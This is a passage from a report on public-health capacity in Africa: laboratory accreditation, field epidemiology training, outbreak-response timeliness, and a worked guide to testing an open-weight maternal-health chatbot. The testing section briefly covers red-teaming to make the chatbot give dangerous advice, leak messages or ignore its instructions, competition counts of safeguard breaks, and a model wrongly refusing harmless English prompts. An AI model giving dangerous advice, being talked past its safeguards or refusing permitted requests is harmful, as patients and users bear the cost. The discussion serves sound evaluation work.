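Countries can reduce the cost by training their own instructors. *Weighing the costs* (Shumba, Nzombe and colleagues, 2014) estimated that covering 120 laboratories in Zimbabwe would cost $322,000 with local trainers and $580,000 with foreign ones. Laboratories must also pay annual fees to keep their accreditation, and *Accreditation of a molecular HIV diagnostic laboratory following the Strengthening Laboratory Management*, a study from Kenya, warns that many facilities cannot afford them.

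### Comparison laboratories and independent auditors

None of the 28 publications that Luman and colleagues reviewed compared SLMTA laboratories with similar ones outside the programme, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway, or because of other aid. The reviewers also worked for the CDC, which had helped to create the programme.

If laboratories had been improving by themselves, those that joined later should have started with higher scores, which allows a rough check. In Uganda, the median starting score was 34% for the group that joined in 2011 and 35% for the group that joined in 2013. Ethiopia's first group started at 40% in 2010, and its three groups in 2013 started between 30% and 41%. Later groups may have included weaker laboratories, but these figures make it unlikely that general progress explains an average gain of 25 points.

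Some auditors were more independent than others. In Botswana, the programme's own trainers audited the laboratories before and after the programme, according to *Accelerating the spread of laboratory quality improvement efforts in Botswana*. In Zimbabwe, one group's trainers also carried out its final audit, although an earlier group had auditors from Uganda, Lesotho and Botswana. Trainers who audit the laboratories they teach have a reason to exaggerate improvement by scoring low at first and high at the end.

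The audits in Kenya were more careful. *Progressing beyond SLMTA* describes final and follow-up audits by certified auditors who had never worked with the laboratory. The researchers left out the baseline scores because uncertified auditors had produced them. Using independent, certified auditors made the final scores more credible, but the study had no reliable baseline for measuring the gain.

Datema and colleagues also warn that an audit shows a laboratory at one moment, and that laboratories can prepare for it. They suggest giving only short notice of audits and deducting points when something that was in place at the last audit has lapsed.

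### After the mentors left

Early results suggested that the gains would last. Yao and Luman had follow-up audits for 92 laboratories, usually about 11 months after the final audit, and 62% had improved further. But those 92 were fewer than a third of the laboratories that had finished, and 11 months is a short time.

*Quality and resilience of clinical laboratories in Rwanda* (Rusanganwa, Nzabahimana and Evander, 2024) followed 47 laboratories over ten years. The average score of 37 district laboratories rose from 35.0% to 64.7% during about a year of support. After support ended, scores fell in 26 of the 37, and by 2019 the average was down to 57.3%, though about three-quarters of the gain remained. Five national and referral laboratories fell further, from 85.8% in 2012, when their mentoring ended, to 64.6% in 2017.

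Another five district laboratories received much more help. They had mentors until 2016, payments linked to their scores until 2015 and an audit every year. Their average score rose from 29.4% in 2011 to 87.2% in 2015. It then fell to 78.4% in 2016, the first year without payments, and to 71.8% in 2017, the first without mentors.

These five laboratories recovered by 2019 with only the yearly audits. Rusanganwa and colleagues report an average of 86.6% for that year, but this is probably a misprint, because their confidence interval, 74.1% to 87.0%, is centred on 80.6%. Either figure is far above the 57.3% in the laboratories that had received no audits since their support ended. Five laboratories are too few to separate the effects of audits, mentors and money. Still, the recovery suggests that regular outside checks can preserve much of the benefit after the more expensive help has stopped.

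### Proficiency testing and wrong results

A high score shows that a laboratory has good procedures, but patients need correct results, which proficiency testing checks directly. An organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories without revealing what they contain, then compares the results each laboratory reports with the known answers and counts the errors. An organiser could test AI testing teams in much the same way by giving them a model with known faults.

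Luman and colleagues found before-and-after results for only two laboratories, both in Kenya. The share of correct answers rose from 60% to 100% between 2010 and 2013 at the national HIV reference laboratory, and from 47% to 87% at a district hospital. These large improvements are more persuasive than a rise in audit points. But the HIV laboratory was among the first in the programme to gain accreditation, so it was not typical.

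After the mentoring, the Mbagathi laboratory did proficiency testing for 45 tests and consistently scored above 80%. Previously it had used only the free samples for tuberculosis and HIV because it could not afford others, so nobody can tell how much its accuracy improved.

Proficiency testing may also improve results without star ratings. *Building laboratory capacity to support HIV care in Nigeria* describes laboratories that joined international schemes while receiving new equipment and training. The schemes were expensive, but every laboratory's results had improved markedly by the second year.

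Staff may take more care with a sample they know is a test, and a laboratory can get a perfect score even if a nurse has put the wrong name on a patient's blood. None of the publications in the 2014 review counted how many patients received wrong results. Several reported faster results or fewer rejected samples, which probably help patients but do not measure accuracy. A hospital in Cameroon that adapted SLMTA for all its departments reported that stillbirths fell from 5% to below 1%. Those figures were a midwife's estimates from birth records, and there was no comparison hospital, so they are very weak evidence that the programme saved lives.

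Proficiency testing has since become more common. ASLM's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that 577 laboratories took part in schemes for PCR, a method that detects a pathogen's genetic material, and that 92.5% passed. It does not compare laboratories with and without stars, which would be a simple way to test whether stars predict accuracy.

ASLM also lost donor funding in 2025. It now wants to expand an affordable African proficiency-testing service and has drawn up a minimum package of laboratory services for countries to protect. If a laboratory can pay for only one outside check, proficiency testing is probably a better choice than accreditation, because it can reveal wrong test results that a review of procedures would miss.

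## Field epidemiology training and outbreak response

A laboratory can confirm an outbreak only after someone has noticed an unusual illness and sent in a sample. Field epidemiologists do much of this work. They look for the source of an infection, trace the people it may have reached and advise officials on how to stop it. Many countries train them through a Field Epidemiology Training Program (FETP), a model that began in 1980 and copies the CDC's course for American disease investigators.

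Trainees usually already work for a health ministry or a national public-health institute. *Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETP) in the Eastern Mediterranean Region and Bangladesh* describes training that is 25% teaching and 75% practice, in which trainees apply what they learn to their own jobs under a mentor. When an outbreak occurs, they help investigate it.

Field epidemiology training has three levels. *The role of Rwanda Field Epidemiology and Laboratory Training Program graduates* (Ruseesa, Hagabimana and colleagues, 2025) gives participant numbers for Rwanda, including people still in training.

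| Level | Length | Who it is mainly for | People trained by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline | 3 months | Local staff, such as surveillance officers and hospital clinical directors | 399 |
| Intermediate | 9 months | District health officials | 33 |
| Advanced | About 2 years | Future leaders at national and district level | 91 |

Frontline trainees attend three workshops and complete two projects where they work. Advanced trainees also learn to investigate outbreaks, assess surveillance systems and carry out research.

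CDC's *Field Epidemiology Training Program (FETP)* reports that more than 25,000 people in more than 90 countries have been trained since 1980. Totals like this are hard to interpret because they can include many people who took only a short course. Three-quarters of the people in Rwanda's programme took the three-month course, so a country can report hundreds of trained staff and still have few who could lead an investigation. Tunisia trained 103 people between 2018 and 2024, but Charaa, Letaief and colleagues (2026), in *Field epidemiology training in Tunisia*, found 0.83 intermediate graduates per 200,000 inhabitants, against an international benchmark of one. Outside the capital's national offices, the figure was 0.57.

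### Costs and where graduates go

Kenya's basic course cost $1,911 per participant for 12 days of teaching, according to *Strengthening health systems in Africa*. The CDC, the World Bank and the Pentagon agency behind the Georgian and Kazakh laboratories paid for the first year, so participants attended free. Training an advanced graduate must cost far more, because it requires two years of salary and mentoring, but published figures are hard to find.

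Money spent on training is wasted if graduates leave public service, and estimates of how many stay depend on what counts as staying. *Building Global Epidemiology and Response Capacity with Field Epidemiology Training Programs* estimates that about 80% of recent graduates still work for their health ministry or its equivalent. In *Field Epidemiology Training Programmes in Africa*, Mukanga, Namusisi and colleagues (2010) traced 261 graduates of the Ugandan and Zimbabwean programmes and found 223 (85%) working in their own country. But only 105 (40% of the 261) worked for a health ministry, while 40 worked for non-governmental organisations and 24 for international agencies.

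These 64 people had not emigrated and might well help in an outbreak, but their government could no longer send them to one. The average also combines very different rates for the two countries. Of the 26 people in Zimbabwe's first five groups, 11 were still in the country, 11 were abroad and four had died. In Uganda, 42 of the first 49 had stayed.

Retirement also reduces staffing over the longer term. The Philippines' field epidemiology training programme produced 128 graduates in 35 years, 49 of whom still worked as government epidemiologists, according to *Creating "boots on the ground"*. Seventeen of those 49 expected to retire within five years, and the programme was producing fewer than four graduates a year.

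Mukanga and colleagues think that graduates stay when the ministry part-owns the programme and has agreed in advance what jobs they will move into. Some countries have created posts for them, such as provincial epidemiologist. In *Evaluation of Advanced Field Epidemiology Training Programs in the Eastern Mediterranean Region*, most of the programmes' technical advisers said that countries needed to offer proper positions and better pay to keep graduates. The same would probably be true of a fellowship for AI testers. Training can also depend on foreign donors, who are the only source of support for Yemen's programme.

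### The 7-1-7 target

The number of graduates does not show whether a country finds outbreaks any sooner. The 7-1-7 target, which public-health researchers proposed in 2021, measures speed directly. A country should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence and notify the responsible health authority within one more day. It then has seven days to complete seven early actions:

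- start an investigation
- assess the risk
- confirm the cause in a laboratory
- begin treatment and infection control in health facilities
- start protective measures in the community
- inform the public
- set up a way to coordinate the response

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) was the first multi-country study of the target. Officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda reconstructed the dates of 41 events between 2018 and 2022.

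| Type of event | Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Early response completed in time | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 11 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Respiratory diseases | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Diseases from food or water | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Diseases spread by insects and similar carriers | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
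| Other | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 41 | 22 (54%) | 29 (71%) | 20 (49%) | 11 (27%) |

Countries took at least one of the seven response actions within a day in 80% of events, but finishing all seven took longer. The median was 31 days for vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles, compared with three for haemorrhagic fevers. Bochner and colleagues suggest that responses to vaccine-preventable diseases are slow partly because several departments of a ministry have to act together.

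The causes of delay differed by stage. Most obstacles to detection were in clinics and communities, and the most common was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification most often failed because whoever found the problem did not tell the right authority. The most frequent obstacle to a full response was a lack of money or other resources to start it, followed by slow laboratory confirmation and shortages of medicines, vaccines and protective equipment.

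These percentages are not national averages, because officials chose events for which they had records. They also assessed their own performance. Bochner and several colleagues worked for Resolve to Save Lives, a non-profit that helped develop the target. Even so, the reviews recorded obstacles that the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) does not cover, such as armed conflict, poor mobile coverage and distrust of health workers.

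WHO and the Pandemic Fund have since adopted 7-1-7 as a measure of progress. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* reports that in Cambodia, 48% of 58 events between 2023 and mid-2025 met all three targets. Detection was again a weak point, with 62% of events meeting that target. *Delayed recognition of Ebola virus disease* (Matson, Chertow and Munster, 2020) found that Ebola outbreaks that went unrecognised for longer also grew larger and lasted longer, which is some evidence that speed matters. This does not prove that delay caused the growth, because outbreaks are often also hard to stop in the places where they go unnoticed.

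### Nigeria's containment of Ebola in 2014

On 20 July 2014, a sick traveller from Liberia landed in Lagos, a city of about 21 million people. *Infectious disease outbreak preparedness and response in Nigeria* describes predictions of an apocalyptic urban outbreak, but Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths, and was free of Ebola three months later.

Nigeria's FETP had begun in 2008 with American support, so the country already had trained staff when the traveller arrived. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of the CDC's work, reports that 13 of the programme's trainees, graduates and trainers joined the response in the first week after confirmation, and 40 physicians the programme had trained joined over the next two weeks. Response teams found more than 800 contacts and made 19,000 home visits to check them for symptoms, about one visit a day to each contact for the standard three weeks of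 monitoring. This would have been very hard to organise with newly hired staff.

Nigeria also had an emergency operations centre, created in 2012 to fight polio. According to *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (2014), the government used the same structure to set up a centre for Ebola. *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) also describes a response that relied on the polio programme's experience and infrastructure. Nigerian leaders still had to decide quickly to move the polio programme's managers and staff to Ebola.

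CDC specialists reached Lagos within 72 hours, the Gates Foundation provided emergency support, and the responders had a treatment unit ready in 14 days.

Nigeria was also lucky in how the virus arrived. One traveller, already ill, brought it by air four months after WHO learned of the epidemic in West Africa. Doctors had good reason to suspect Ebola, and investigators had a single chain of infection to follow. Someone who crossed a land border while still feeling well could have infected many more people before anyone noticed. Preparation probably explains how Nigeria monitored hundreds of contacts at short notice, but not why there weren't more.

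### Rwanda's Marburg outbreak in 2024

Rwanda had 66 confirmed cases and 15 deaths in its first outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. Four graduates of the Field Epidemiology Training Programme began to investigate on 25 September 2024, two days before the government declared the outbreak. On the day of the declaration, ten more graduates and five trainees joined the national command post. Graduates later led the national teams for surveillance, case investigation and contact follow-up. The response clearly benefited from the CDC's years of funding and advice for their programme.

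Ruseesa and colleagues asked all 523 people in the programme about their part in the response. Of the 209 who replied, 182 had worked on it, and 89% of those were already civil servants. The participation rate across the whole programme is probably lower, because people who had worked on the outbreak had more reason to reply. Nearly all of those who had worked on it said the training had prepared them well, but this is weak evidence of quality because programme staff helped to run the survey and graduates were judging themselves.

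Hospitals and emergency supplies contributed more to the low death rate. About 23% of patients died, compared with 24% to 90% in other Marburg outbreaks. *Increasing Occurrence of Marburg Virus Outbreaks in Africa* credits intensive care, including mechanical ventilation. Foreign partners also provided an experimental vaccine for health workers and contacts. *Emerging Strategies and Progress in the Medical Management of Marburg Virus Disease* describes treatment with the antiviral remdesivir and an experimental antibody.

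Rwanda also had some luck. Viral genomes suggest that the virus jumped from an animal to a person only once and then spread through short chains of transmission. All confirmed cases were in the capital, and most were health workers at two hospitals, which made contacts easier to find. But the high number of infected staff suggests that the virus spread inside the hospitals before anyone recognised it.

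### The failure in West Africa

Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had much less in place when Ebola reached them and killed more than 11,000 people. *The geography of waiting* dates the first known death to 28 December 2013 and says WHO was notified 12 weeks later, on 23 March 2014. By then the virus had spread from Guinea to the other two countries. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* adds that governments and agencies did not immediately coordinate a response even after they knew what the disease was.

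Guinea had no field epidemiology training program until 2016, when the CDC helped set one up (CDC, *Strengthening Guinea's Global Health Security Workforce*). Liberians and Sierra Leoneans could train in Ghana from 2007, but few did. *Needs assessment of the advanced Ghana field epidemiology and laboratory training program* reports 192 graduates by March 2024, of whom about 17 came from Liberia and 13 from Sierra Leone, and some of those must have graduated after the epidemic.

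Guinea faced a harder problem than Nigeria, so comparing the two does not show that trained staff made the difference. A review written during the epidemic, *Transmission dynamics and control of Ebola virus disease (EVD)*, notes that this was reportedly the first Ebola outbreak in West Africa, that the early symptoms resemble malaria, and that poor countries had few means of testing for the virus. Even a well-trained investigator in Guinea might not have thought of Ebola, whereas doctors in Lagos had heard of it by July.

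Emergency aid came too late to prevent a regional epidemic but helped end it. As part of that aid, Nigeria sent 196 public-health professionals to Liberia and Sierra Leone, according to *Commemorating a decade of service*.

### Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026

The 2026 Ebola outbreak is a more recent comparison. Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no licensed vaccine or treatment, spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and crossed into Uganda in May.

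Ugandan officials and their partners reviewed their own response in July. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uganda took six days to detect the virus, less than one day to notify the authorities and two days to complete the early response. Uganda had confirmed 20 cases by 8 July, 15 imported from the DRC and only five acquired in Uganda. WHO announced the end of the outbreak in August.

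Uganda already had much of what it used, including trained response teams, an 84-bed treatment unit and emergency supplies. Kayiwa and colleagues attribute this to nearly two decades of investment after earlier outbreaks. They also credit leadership, since the health ministry appointed someone to run the response within three hours after the outbreak was confirmed.

Detection was less impressive than it looks from the six-day figure. The first patient went to a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May, but the alert came from a local leader of the Congolese community on 14 May, the day the patient died. Health workers had been slow to suspect Ebola because patients mostly had fever and stomach symptoms without obvious bleeding. Ugandan officials had also heard informally about suspected cases across the border. In 2022, without such a warning, Uganda took about six weeks to detect an outbreak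 of Sudan virus, another species of Ebola virus. That outbreak reached 142 confirmed cases. Uganda had been training field epidemiologists since 1994, so a trained workforce was not enough to ensure early detection. Many of the first patients in 2022 had gone to private clinics poorly connected to the national surveillance system.

*Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reports that the earliest known patient in the DRC fell ill on 24 April and that a laboratory detected the virus 20 days later. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. The DRC had had 16 earlier Ebola outbreaks, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

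Armed conflict and displacement are more convincing explanations. Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Notes from the Field* that in August teams identified 10.6 contacts per case, against a target of at least 20, and that 59% of confirmed deaths occurred outside treatment units. *The cost of blind spots* also blames the closure of USAID for weakening detection. Emergency help arrived, but Cullinan (2026) wrote in September, in *DRC's Ebola Outbreak*, that nobody could say for sure how many agencies were responding or how many people they employed.

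Uganda's success does not show that it would have done better in the DRC's position. Uganda had to contain a small number of imported cases, mostly in people looking for medical care, while the DRC had to find patients in places that health workers could not always reach safely.

### How much difference training makes

Trained investigators were prominent in the outbreak responses in Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda, but so were capable ministries, working laboratories and fast outside help. A government that can keep a training programme going for 15 years is probably more capable in other ways too.

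Studies of the programmes rarely help separate these influences, because they tend to rely on the opinions of graduates and their employers. For example, the review *Evaluation of field epidemiology training programs* includes a survey of 162 frontline graduates in six countries, 87.7% of whom reported often being involved in responding effectively to outbreaks. A better study would compare how quickly similar districts with and without graduates detect outbreaks.

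The study by Bochner and colleagues offers an indirect check. Officials named 162 things that had helped them act quickly and 129 causes of delay. A sufficient and well-trained public-health workforce accounted for 11 of the former, and staff shortages for seven of the latter. The researchers matched 248 of these 291 answers to JEE indicators: 45 concerned channels for reporting disease, 22 having enough staff, and only two an FETP or similar course. Training may have contributed to some of the other answers, such as good reporting, so these counts could understate its value, but they still suggest that trained people depend heavily on the system around them.

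Long-term trends in how quickly outbreaks are detected are inconclusive, and neither of the following results isolates the effect of training. Matson and colleagues found that the average time to detect an Ebola outbreak had hardly changed in more than 40 years, even though FETPs had spread across much of Africa by the end of that period. Bochner and colleagues cite a study of 296 outbreaks of various diseases in WHO's African region, which found that detection became faster between 2017 and 2019.

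One of the clearest improvements came when Nigeria set up a fund that could pay for outbreak investigations at short notice. The median response time fell from six days to two. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed. But Nigeria had already been training investigators for years, and it seems likely that some of them had been waiting for money to travel. A donor that has already paid for training could probably get more from it by adding a small fund of this kind.

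Governments could test the value of training at little extra cost. Few can train staff in every district at once, so a health ministry could choose at random which districts go first and compare their 7-1-7 times with those of districts still waiting. Tunisia already has a count of the graduates working in each of its 24 governorates, and would mainly need to record when each outbreak began and when somebody noticed it.

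## What it takes to test an open-weight model locally

Suppose a health ministry wants to offer pregnant women advice by text message in Kiswahili. It has chosen an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, roughly the size at which the quality of health answers began to level off in Ren's tests. The model will look up answers in the national guidelines and pass urgent cases to nurses. Before launch, the ministry wants to know how often the service would give dangerous advice. The ministry and its figures are invented, but real evaluators follow much the same steps.

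The ministry cannot count on the developer to have done this work. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that researchers could match to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested more models in private. Even a thorough developer would not have tested the model with this ministry's guidelines, instructions and nurses.

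The most useful starting point is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates it to 24 July 2026. The network has ten members, including Kenya, which has taken part in its joint tests. The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software scores the answers, often with the help of another language model. It does not cover red-teaming, writing new tests or interpreting the results. The ministry needs all three, so it will have to find guidance on them elsewhere.

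### Setting the objective

The network says evaluators should decide why they are testing and then define exactly what they will measure. "Is the chatbot safe?" is too vague, so the ministry could instead measure how often the service fails to tell a woman to seek urgent care when her message describes a danger sign. Its midwives would have to list the danger signs and agree on what counts as urgent.

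That measure alone would reward a service that sent every woman to hospital, so the ministry must also measure how often the service raises a false alarm over a harmless question. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has a similar problem with its safety index. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

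The ministry should also set its pass mark before it sees any results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) suggests listing the failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, then fixing and retesting the system until they are gone. For other failures, it suggests comparing the system with an earlier version, a similar system or human performance. Nurses also make mistakes, so the ministry could put the same questions to its own and compare the results.

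### Fixing the version and running it

The ministry downloads the weights once, keeps that copy and records its checksum, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It also records the model's standing instructions, the guideline documents and every setting. Without these records, nobody could tell later whether a different result came from a change in the model or in its instructions, documents or settings.

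A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it takes up 15 gigabytes and can run on a much cheaper graphics card, though the card also needs spare memory for the conversation. Compression can change the model's answers, so the ministry has to test the compressed version if it will deploy that version. It can rent a server for early tests that use invented questions, since these contain no patient data. The final test should run on the hardware and software that will serve the public.

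The network warns that compression, bugs in the software that runs the model, or a wrongly formatted conversation can make a locally run model perform worse, and that overall scores may not reveal why. To catch such problems, the engineer can first run a few published test questions and compare the results with the developer's. If the developer reports 80% and the ministry gets 55%, the engineer should look for a fault before anyone tests the model's medical advice.

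Two free tools, Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute and Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, automate much of the routine work of testing. (This Moonshot is unrelated to Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi.) Both tools send prompts to a model, handle errors and log the answers, and both include many public benchmarks. An engineer can add the ministry's own questions and do a small run to catch mistakes before the full one.

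### Writing prompts with native speakers

Translating an English test by machine costs almost nothing, but it can introduce errors. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) machine-translated 4,900 prompts about social groups, then asked native speakers to check the Kiswahili. The speakers found errors of grammar, tense and vocabulary throughout. For example, the software had invented the word "Msikh" for a Sikh, when the Kiswahili word is "Mkalasinga". A similar error in a question about bleeding could lead evaluators to misjudge whether a model is safe.

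The study also shows why an English test is a poor substitute for one in Kiswahili. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts but none of the Kiswahili ones. The prompts were harmless, so the refusals were mistakes, and Kiswahili speakers were arguably better served. But whatever triggered refusals in English did not do so in Kiswahili, so a ministry could not assume that more useful safeguards would work in both languages. The network's members already agree that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

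The ministry's midwives and other native speakers write the questions themselves, the way women text, with abbreviations, spelling mistakes and English words mixed in. They also list what a safe answer must contain. Women from several regions should check the wording, because nurses in the capital may not know how a teenager on the coast describes her symptoms.

Some questions have to stay hidden from the engineers, because if they adjust the chatbot until it passes a set of questions, its score on that set will overstate how well it performs. The network calls testing on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping the rest for the final test, but adds that the number of questions matters more than the percentage. The ministry writes 500 questions, all describing danger signs, and keeps 400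 for the final test. It tests for false alarms with a separate, smaller set of harmless questions.

### What a count of failures can show

The service fails on 20 of the 400 questions, or 5%. Another 400 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure, so the ministry also needs a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The Wilson method, which Zhang and colleagues used, gives a range of about 3.3% to 7.6%. If the ministry had set its limit at 4%, this test could not show whether the service met it.

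The interval applies only to questions like the ones in the test. If no woman from the coast helped write them, the failure rate on the coast could be well outside the interval. Answers to the same question tend to be similar, so asking 400 questions five times each gives less information than asking 2,000 different questions. Repetition is still useful because it reveals questions that the service answers safely on one day and dangerously on the next.

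An average can also hide a serious problem. Suppose 50 of the questions were about bleeding and accounted for eight of the 20 failures. The failure rate would be 16% for bleeding (with an interval of roughly 8% to 29%) and 3.4% for everything else. The ministry would need more questions about bleeding to measure that rate precisely, but it would already have enough evidence to delay the launch.

A service that gives no dangerous answers to 300 test questions could still have a true failure rate near 1%, because a service with exactly that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). Dividing three by the number of questions gives a rough estimate of the highest failure rate still plausible after a perfect result. For a service as busy as PROMPTS, a 1% failure rate would mean 150 dangerous answers a day. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with similar confidence would take about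 3,000 questions without a failure.

### Correcting the errors of a judge model

Two clinicians can read 400 answers, but they cannot do so after every change to the service. Many evaluators use a judge model, a language model that scores the answers automatically. A judge model can miss real failures or flag safe answers as failures. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of safe answers it passes.

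Suppose 20 of 400 answers are real failures, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It correctly flags 16 of the 20 failures and wrongly flags 19 of the 380 safe answers. The measured failure rate is therefore 35 out of 400, or 8.75%, when the true rate is 5%. More than half of the flagged answers are safe.

The apparent rate is the real failures it catches plus the safe answers it wrongly flags. Rearranging that sum gives the true rate:

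true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0375 / 0.75, which is 5%.

The correction removes the bias but increases the uncertainty. With 35 of 400 answers flagged, the interval is about 6.4% to 11.9% before correction and 1.8% to 9.2% after. The corrected interval is much wider than the 3.3% to 7.6% from human scoring, and it assumes that the ministry knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly.

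The ministry can get those two numbers only from human labels, and it needs them for each language. Zhang and colleagues had a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify the same social media posts in English and in a Kiswahili translation. Its accuracy was lower in Kiswahili, falling from 90.3% to 82.3% at recognising a source of stress and from 96.4% to 92.4% at recognising whether a post was about COVID-19. Nobody had checked the translations, so translation errors may explain part of the fall.

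A ministry that corrected its Kiswahili results using the judge's sensitivity and specificity in English could get a badly wrong failure rate. If the judge's sensitivity in Kiswahili were 60% and its specificity 90%, it would flag 12.5% of answers. Correcting this with the English figures would give a failure rate of 10%, twice the true rate. If the judge instead missed half of the failures and wrongly flagged only 2% of safe answers, the same correction would give −0.8%, which is at least an obvious error because a failure rate can't be negative.

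A high rate of agreement between the judge and clinicians is not enough either. If 5% of answers are dangerous, a judge that passed every answer would agree with the clinicians 95% of the time but miss every dangerous answer. Measuring sensitivity, the share of dangerous answers the judge catches, requires real failures, and a fairly good service produces few. If clinicians label 400 answers and find 20 failures, and the judge caught 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 58% to 92%. The ministry can add dangerous answers from earlier versions, though these may be easier to detect.

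For a first test of this size, the ministry should probably have clinicians score everything. The judge becomes worthwhile later, once the clinicians' labels exist. Simple rules can also replace the judge for some checks, such as whether an urgent answer includes the emergency number.

### Testing the application as well as the model

So far the ministry has mostly tested the model's advice, but the women will use a system that combines the model with the guideline search, the filters, the message history and the handover to nurses. The Singapore AI Safety Institute points out that a model with excellent benchmark scores can still fail once a developer adds these parts. For example, the model may recognise pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, but the search may retrieve an outdated guideline. A filter meant to block sexual content may also block a question about vaginal bleeding.

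A system test sends each message along the same route as a woman's text, with the same filters and message history. It should run on an isolated copy so that false emergencies do not reach nurses on duty. Testers check what the system did as well as what it wrote. For example, if the chatbot tells a woman that a nurse will call, they check that the alert arrived. When something fails, they test the parts one at a time to find the cause.

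Methods for testing systems are less settled than those for testing models. The network's members agreed in San Diego in December 2025 that evaluators should test systems, but they had not settled on how. Singapore's July 2026 advice still lists comparing results between systems as an unsolved problem.

Red-teaming should also cover the whole application. The ministry's team needs a midwife, native speakers and somebody who understands software security. They try to make the service give dangerous advice, reveal another woman's messages or ignore its instructions, and they record each attempt that works.

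If a small team tests a model for a few days and finds no way past its safeguards, that proves little. The American company Gray Swan runs public red-teaming competitions, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people took part in the one in November 2026. Only 1,179 of them, or 26%, broke a model's safeguards, but together they did so 157,308 times. A ministry that happened to recruit five of the other 74% could wrongly conclude that its chatbot was secure. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes across its competitions, far more than most ministries could afford, but several countries with similar Kiswahili services could run a smaller competition together.

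### Reporting the results and testing again

The report should let a reader judge how far to trust the 5% figure. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators give the purpose, the method, the exact system and its settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. If the company that built the chatbot also paid the testers, the report should disclose that. Almost every score should come with a confidence interval. In the Canadian example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better.

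Some details should stay private, including successful attacks and the hidden test questions, which could otherwise end up in a future model's training data. The ministry can publish a summary, give the developer a full list of faults and share sensitive findings with trusted institutes abroad. It should not use confidentiality as an excuse to hide embarrassing failure rates.

The result is valid only for the version the ministry tested. Ren's gains in Zanzibar came from rewriting the instructions alone, and a careless rewrite could do as much harm. The ministry should therefore test again whenever it changes the weights, the compression, the instructions, the guidelines or the filters. It should also keep checking a sample of real conversations after launch, because women may ask things nobody predicted.

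When testers compare two versions of a model, they should give both the same questions and compare the results question by question. Suppose an update cuts failures from 20 to 12. Both versions failed six of the questions, only the old one failed another 14, and only the new one failed a different six. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time. The update may well be an improvement, but the evidence is weak, and midwives should read the six new failures before anybody installs it.

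Each round of repairs also makes the hidden questions less useful, since the engineers learn what is in them. The ministry needs to write some new ones every time.

### What the test would cost

The network advises evaluators to balance thoroughness against cost but gives no prices. Because wages and server rents differ so much between countries, a ministry would do better to budget in hours and then apply local rates. These are rough planning assumptions for the invented ministry, not measured averages.

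| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | 500, at 15 minutes each | 125 |
| Checking the language | 500, at 5 minutes each | 42 |
| Scoring answers | Two clinicians, 400 answers each, at 3 minutes | 40 |
| Settling disagreements | 40 answers, three people, 10 minutes | 20 |
| Red-teaming | Five people for three days | 120 |
| Engineering | One person for three weeks | 120 |
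| Writing the report | One person for one week | 40 |
| Total | | 507 |

That is about 13 weeks of work for one person, although no single person would have all the skills. A second language would repeat the first four rows and add 227 hours. The smaller test for false alarms would be extra.

Machine time is a minor expense by comparison. Asking 400 questions five times produces 2,000 answers. At 300 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, that is 600,000 tokens, which take three hours and 20 minutes to generate at 50 tokens a second. Twenty such runs, including failed ones, would take about 67 hours. A ministry could rent a server for that long instead of buying one just for testing. If it uses a commercial model to judge the answers, it can save money by submitting them in batches, which halved the price for Zhang and colleagues.

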